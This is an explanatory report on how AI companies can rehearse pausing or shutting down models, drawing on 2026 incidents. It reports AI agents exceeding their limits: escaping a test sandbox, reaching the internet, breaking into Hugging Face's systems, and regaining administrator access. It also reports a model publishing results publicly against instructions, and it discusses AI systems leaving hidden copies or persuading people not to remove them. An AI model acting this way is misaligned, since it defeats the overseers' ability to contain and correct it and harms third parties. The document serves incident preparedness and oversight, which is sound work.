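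Planners can also test whether commercial pressure affects how managers read the evidence. They could send the same test results to 40 managers and ask each one privately whether the model has crossed the threshold. Half, chosen at random, would read that the launch is eight days away, and the other half that it is eight months away. If far fewer managers in the first group answer yes, the launch date is probably influencing their judgement, since it has no bearing on what the model can do. A small gap, such as 12 of 20 against 16 of 20, could easily be chance.

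The company can get better evidence from its real launches. An evaluator could fill in the same score sheet at each launch, recording how long the decision took, whether executives followed the rule and whether they heard the dissent. If executives follow the rule in every exercise but set it aside in two of the next five launches, the board will know how much to trust the exercises.

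## Rehearsing a pause or shutdown

When executives decide to stop a model, they could mean halting a training run, cutting off staff access to the model, cutting off customer access, or disconnecting the machines from power or the network. An engineer who can halt a training run may be unable to cut off customer access to the finished model, so a company has to rehearse these actions separately.

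### Four ways to stop a model

| Action | Who would usually order it | What depends on it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The head of research, or staff on call in an emergency | The release schedule, and any model that builds on this one | Continue from the last saved version |
| Withdraw a model from staff | The head of research or the head of security | Experiments, coding and perhaps security monitoring | Restore access to a few people first |
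| Withdraw a model from customers | The chief executive, or a government | Customers' products and services | Restore one platform or group of customers at a time |
| Cut power or network | Infrastructure staff, or the owner of the data centre | Everything else on those machines, perhaps including the responders' tools | Restart machines and services in the right order |

**Stopping training.** Engineers lose little work if they stop a training run just after saving it, but deciding whether it is safe to resume can take much longer than stopping. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff reviewed paused research jobs one by one to decide which could resume,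 and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. The largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

If a company pauses 400 jobs and each takes 20 minutes to review, one reviewer needs 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to review them all. A company should therefore decide before an emergency which jobs to review first.

In a separate case, OpenAI withdrew staff access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model got around restrictions during limited use by staff. In one test, the model published its results on a public website although it was told to post them only in the company's internal chat.

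OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that can pause a session. Before restoring limited access, staff replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is a good way to reverse a withdrawal because staff retest the fault that caused it. OpenAI did not publish who ordered the pause or how long it took to cut off every user, which an exercise could measure.

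**Withdrawing a model from customers.** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor but complied.

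The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. A tabletop exercise could reveal this kind of problem if the facilitator asked for a partial withdrawal, such as cutting off one country or one risky use, and an engineer had to explain how to do it.

Anthropic restored the models in stages. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, but customers who used it through other companies' cloud platforms waited longer. It came back with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless requests. A company that rehearses restoring a model should therefore practise telling customers what has changed as well as when they can use it again.

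**Cutting power or network.** On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network connections from jobs in the affected research environment. A block this broad is useful when responders don't know which job is dangerous, but it also interrupts harmless work. Cutting power is even cruder, because it leaves the model weights intact on the disks and erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need.

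OpenAI did not have to use all four actions. One of the two models involved in the July attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were also using. For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that stayed on in the public version. The company stopped the tests and kept the public version available.

### Warnings before the July incident

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the 19 July alert. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents taking a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal software service, responders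 found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and closed the route they had found.

The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet by another route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the 5 July response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, although colleagues had seen them do so in May.

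| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | OpenAI receives an alert and begins to stop the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face. It also publishes its account of the separate pause |
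| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role in the attack |

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since staff could have restarted it with the same incomplete understanding they had on 7 July. An exercise therefore needs to include the decision to restart. The facilitator could tell players that engineers have fixed the known fault, then ask them what evidence they need before resuming. One player could hold a report from another team, like the one from May, and the evaluator could record whether anyone asks that team for information.

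The decision of 27 June would also make a good exercise. Planners could change the details, give the alert separately to ten on-call engineers with only the information available at the time, and ask each one whether they would stop the test. They should mix in alerts from harmless tests so that nobody can score well by stopping every test. If eight of the ten let the dangerous test continue, the company probably needs a clearer rule more than better engineers.

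OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so a pause should follow detection within about an hour. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first foothold in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access in several others. A response that took five and a half hours, like the one on 19 July, would use up much of that time.

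A drill can test the 30-minute rule with an ambiguous alert and a timer. Some engineers may call an alert false at the last minute to avoid stopping a colleague's work, so a second person should check afterwards whether the evidence justified that decision. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. Planners could check a system like that by leaving an exercise alert unanswered and seeing whether the software stops a dummy job.

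OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident when it made the estimate, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

### Telling another company

Between 16 and 20 July, each company had evidence the other needed. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation, and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its records.

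Two companies could rehearse this together. Planners would give each company's security team half the evidence and time how long the teams took to compare it. Something as simple as a contact address that nobody reads at weekends could cause a delay. Planners should use invented company names in the shared material, because a leaked exercise message that seemed to describe a real attack could frighten customers.

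The law may not require a company to disclose an AI incident promptly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm to people or very large damage. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and a spokesperson said the company had spoken to law enforcement, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

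Responders have to copy the logs before they shut anything down, as they do after a suspected theft. The agents' messages disappeared from the software service when OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, but responders had preserved the old storage. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to keep internal documents. In a drill, the evaluator could ask for one log from the hour before the shutdown and fail the team if nobody can produce it.

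### When responders lose their own tools

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, its staff first tried to use AI models from other companies to analyse the logs. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that the models were American.

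The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could download and run on their own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

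A shutdown could cause the same difficulty inside an AI company. Its engineers may use a model to read logs, write repairs and monitor other models. If they suspect that model, withdrawing it removes its help when they have the most work, but keeping it running means investigating with a model they don't trust. Anthropic's customers faced a related problem in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies.

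Planners can add this problem to an exercise with one inject telling players that the model reading their logs belongs to the same family as the suspect model. The players then have to continue with a backup. Twice a year, staff could also give the backup model the logs of an old incident and compare its findings with what investigators established. This would test whether the backup is accurate enough to use, since a model could answer every request and still miss half of the affected accounts.

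Besides an open-weight model, a company could use a provider's trusted-access programme as a backup. OpenAI has one that lets trusted defenders use its models for security work, but it gave Hugging Face access only after the attack. A company that might need such access should apply before an incident and test it with realistic logs. It would still need an alternative in case the provider withdrew the model.

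### Plans for a loss of control

Researchers have begun to write plans for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the work into detection, verification, response and recovery. The response begins with containment, which means stopping the system from operating freely, for example by cutting it off from data centres or networks. Responders must then remove the threat before relaxing containment, or the danger will return.

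Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, but OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the same danger in a far smaller incident. Staff had closed one route out of the test environment, and the agents soon found another.

For accidental losses of control, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If an AI system deliberately resists control, he recommends that authorities take increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The most extreme measures include shutting down power grids, which could endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

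In the first hour, responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. The agents in July deliberately worked around OpenAI's controls, but they were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found no sign that they had a larger plan. A company's best first move is probably to use the circuit breaker, because stopping the agents' jobs helps whichever kind of incident it is, and its engineers can practise this often. The decision to shut down a power grid belongs to a government, and officials can only sensibly rehearse it as a discussion.

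In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers write clear rules for escalating an incident, train staff in them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They want governments to agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control, consider compulsory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns. When they wrote, there was no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

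A threshold has to distinguish between incidents of very different severity. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort loss-of-control events into three degrees by how much harm they cause and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, while a "strict" one is permanent and could lead to human extinction. The July attack was probably a deviation. But nobody can judge the final harm in the first hour, so the trigger for a response has to be something visible, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test.

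### Can a company switch off every copy?

Gruetzemacher doubts that containment would always end an incident. An AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies on other devices, persuade people not to remove it, or start again once they relax their precautions. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

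In July, OpenAI had simpler problems. Staff found the saved version still in use after the main shutdown. On 19 July, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Switching off a model does not remove the accounts, keys and files it created, so responders need to look for those as well.

A company can estimate how many copies of a model its staff would miss. Planners hide ten dummy copies, which look like saved versions of a model but contain nothing useful, where researchers normally store files. A team that doesn't know the locations then has to find every copy.

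Estimated number of real copies = real copies found ÷ share of dummy copies found

If the team finds 40 real copies and eight of the ten dummies, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50 real copies, so about ten are probably still missing. But with only ten dummies, the team's true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the number of real copies from about 41 to 90. The result is therefore better evidence that the inventory is incomplete than of how many copies are missing.

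The method also assumes that the dummies are as hard to find as the real copies. It can't reveal copies that a thief has taken or that an AI system has hidden outside the company. The best remedy for forgotten copies is probably to limit where researchers can save a model.

### Breaking live systems on purpose

Some technology companies already test how they would cope with a shutdown by causing failures in systems that people are using. Google's annual company-wide disaster-recovery test lasts several days. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, wrote in 2012 that engineers break live systems and that the organisers keep some experts and leaders from taking part. Leaving out experts shows whether anyone else can do their work, which a tabletop exercise full of senior people can't test.

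Meta holds "storm" drills, in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On 4 October 2021, it had an outage larger than any it had rehearsed. During routine maintenance, a bug in a checking tool let through a command that disconnected the network linking Meta's data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

The outage also disabled many of Meta's repair tools, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. In its account of the outage, Meta acknowledged that it had never held a storm drill simulating the loss of this entire network. But earlier drills had taught engineers to bring services back gradually, which helped them avoid overloading the systems when users returned.

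These tests have a different aim from a shutdown exercise, so an AI company can't simply copy them. If one of Google's or Meta's data centres fails, other machines should take over so that users notice nothing. If an AI company is shutting down a dangerous model, the same kind of takeover could keep the model running. Software that manages large groups of machines also often restarts jobs that stop unexpectedly. In a shutdown exercise, engineers should therefore check again an hour after the shutdown that the model is still off.

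### From a discussion to a live pause

A company can work up to a live test through four exercises, fixing the faults from each one before it starts the next.

| Exercise | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Disagreement about who may stop or restart a model | Whether the commands work |
| Test on a spare cluster | Missing permissions, and jobs that restart themselves | Real users and forgotten connections between systems |
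| Timed withdrawal of one internal model | Work and tools that depend on the model | Customers, and the largest training runs |
| Announced live pause | Whether a real training run stops and resumes properly | Whether executives would order a pause in a crisis |

The tabletop could begin with an urgent message from the chief executive that says only "stop the model". Before discussing it, each player writes down which of the four actions the message requires and who must carry it out. Later, a government order arrives on a Friday evening and applies to only some users. The players must also write the restart conditions before they agree to the stop, while nobody is complaining about the delay.

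For the second exercise, engineers run 50 dummy jobs on a spare cluster, a group of machines that no real work depends on. The on-call engineer has 15 minutes to stop them all and save their logs. Planners set some jobs to restart automatically and start others from an account the engineer would not expect. The team passes if no job is running an hour later. Staff can also disconnect this cluster from the network completely to check whether their phones, door passes and written instructions still work.

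In the third exercise, the company withdraws one internal model from all staff and automated tools for two hours. It announces the week but not the hour, and it chooses a model that no security monitor depends on. Engineers record when the model answers its last request and what stops working. Suppose they cut off most users in four minutes, but an automated coding tool keeps using the model for another 50 minutes. Participants in a tabletop exercise would probably have missed that tool because they wouldn't have known about it.

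In the last exercise, engineers pause a real training run on a date everyone knows. They save the run, stop it for 30 minutes and then resume it. They need a written rollback plan that names the person who can end the exercise early and lists the steps for restarting and the conditions for abandoning the exercise, such as any effect on customers. They should already have practised the restart on the spare cluster. A second engineer should have separate access to the controls in case the first loses access.

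None of these exercises withdraws a model from paying customers, and a company should rarely do that just for practice. Instead, when it retires an old model, engineers can time how long they take to end access through every platform and check whether any copy still answers requests. The company might also ask a few customers to switch to a backup model for an afternoon. Neither test would reproduce the sudden loss of a popular model, but both could reveal a platform that the company can't control directly.

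### Is a live test worth the risk?

Rehearsing a live pause costs more than discussing one, though perhaps less than executives expect. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each. A 30-minute pause followed by 90 minutes of restarting would waste two hours of computing, or $60,000. That is 20 times the $3,000 cost of a two-hour tabletop exercise for ten people at $150 an hour each. Two weeks without the same chips would cost about $10 million. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

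The more serious risk is that a live test causes an incident. The training run might not resume properly, or the pause might disable a service that nobody knew depended on the paused system. An intruder could take advantage of a day when security staff expect strange alerts. A company should postpone the exercise if it is handling another incident or can't restore the system on its spare cluster. These precautions would catch many faults while the consequences were still small, though they would not make a live test safe.

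The first three exercises will probably reveal most of the basic faults, such as missing permissions, forgotten copies and unclear authority. Until a company has corrected those, it has little reason to interrupt a large training run. After that, a live pause can show whether the procedure still works with thousands of machines and many teams. A reasonable schedule might be a spare-cluster test every quarter, an internal withdrawal twice a year and one live pause a year, although no study has compared schedules.

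The restart deserves as much practice as the shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the damage will be manageable. His argument concerns national infrastructure, but it plausibly applies to companies too. An executive who has seen engineers restart a training run in 90 minutes has less reason to hesitate to pause it over an uncertain alert than one who fears losing a month's work.
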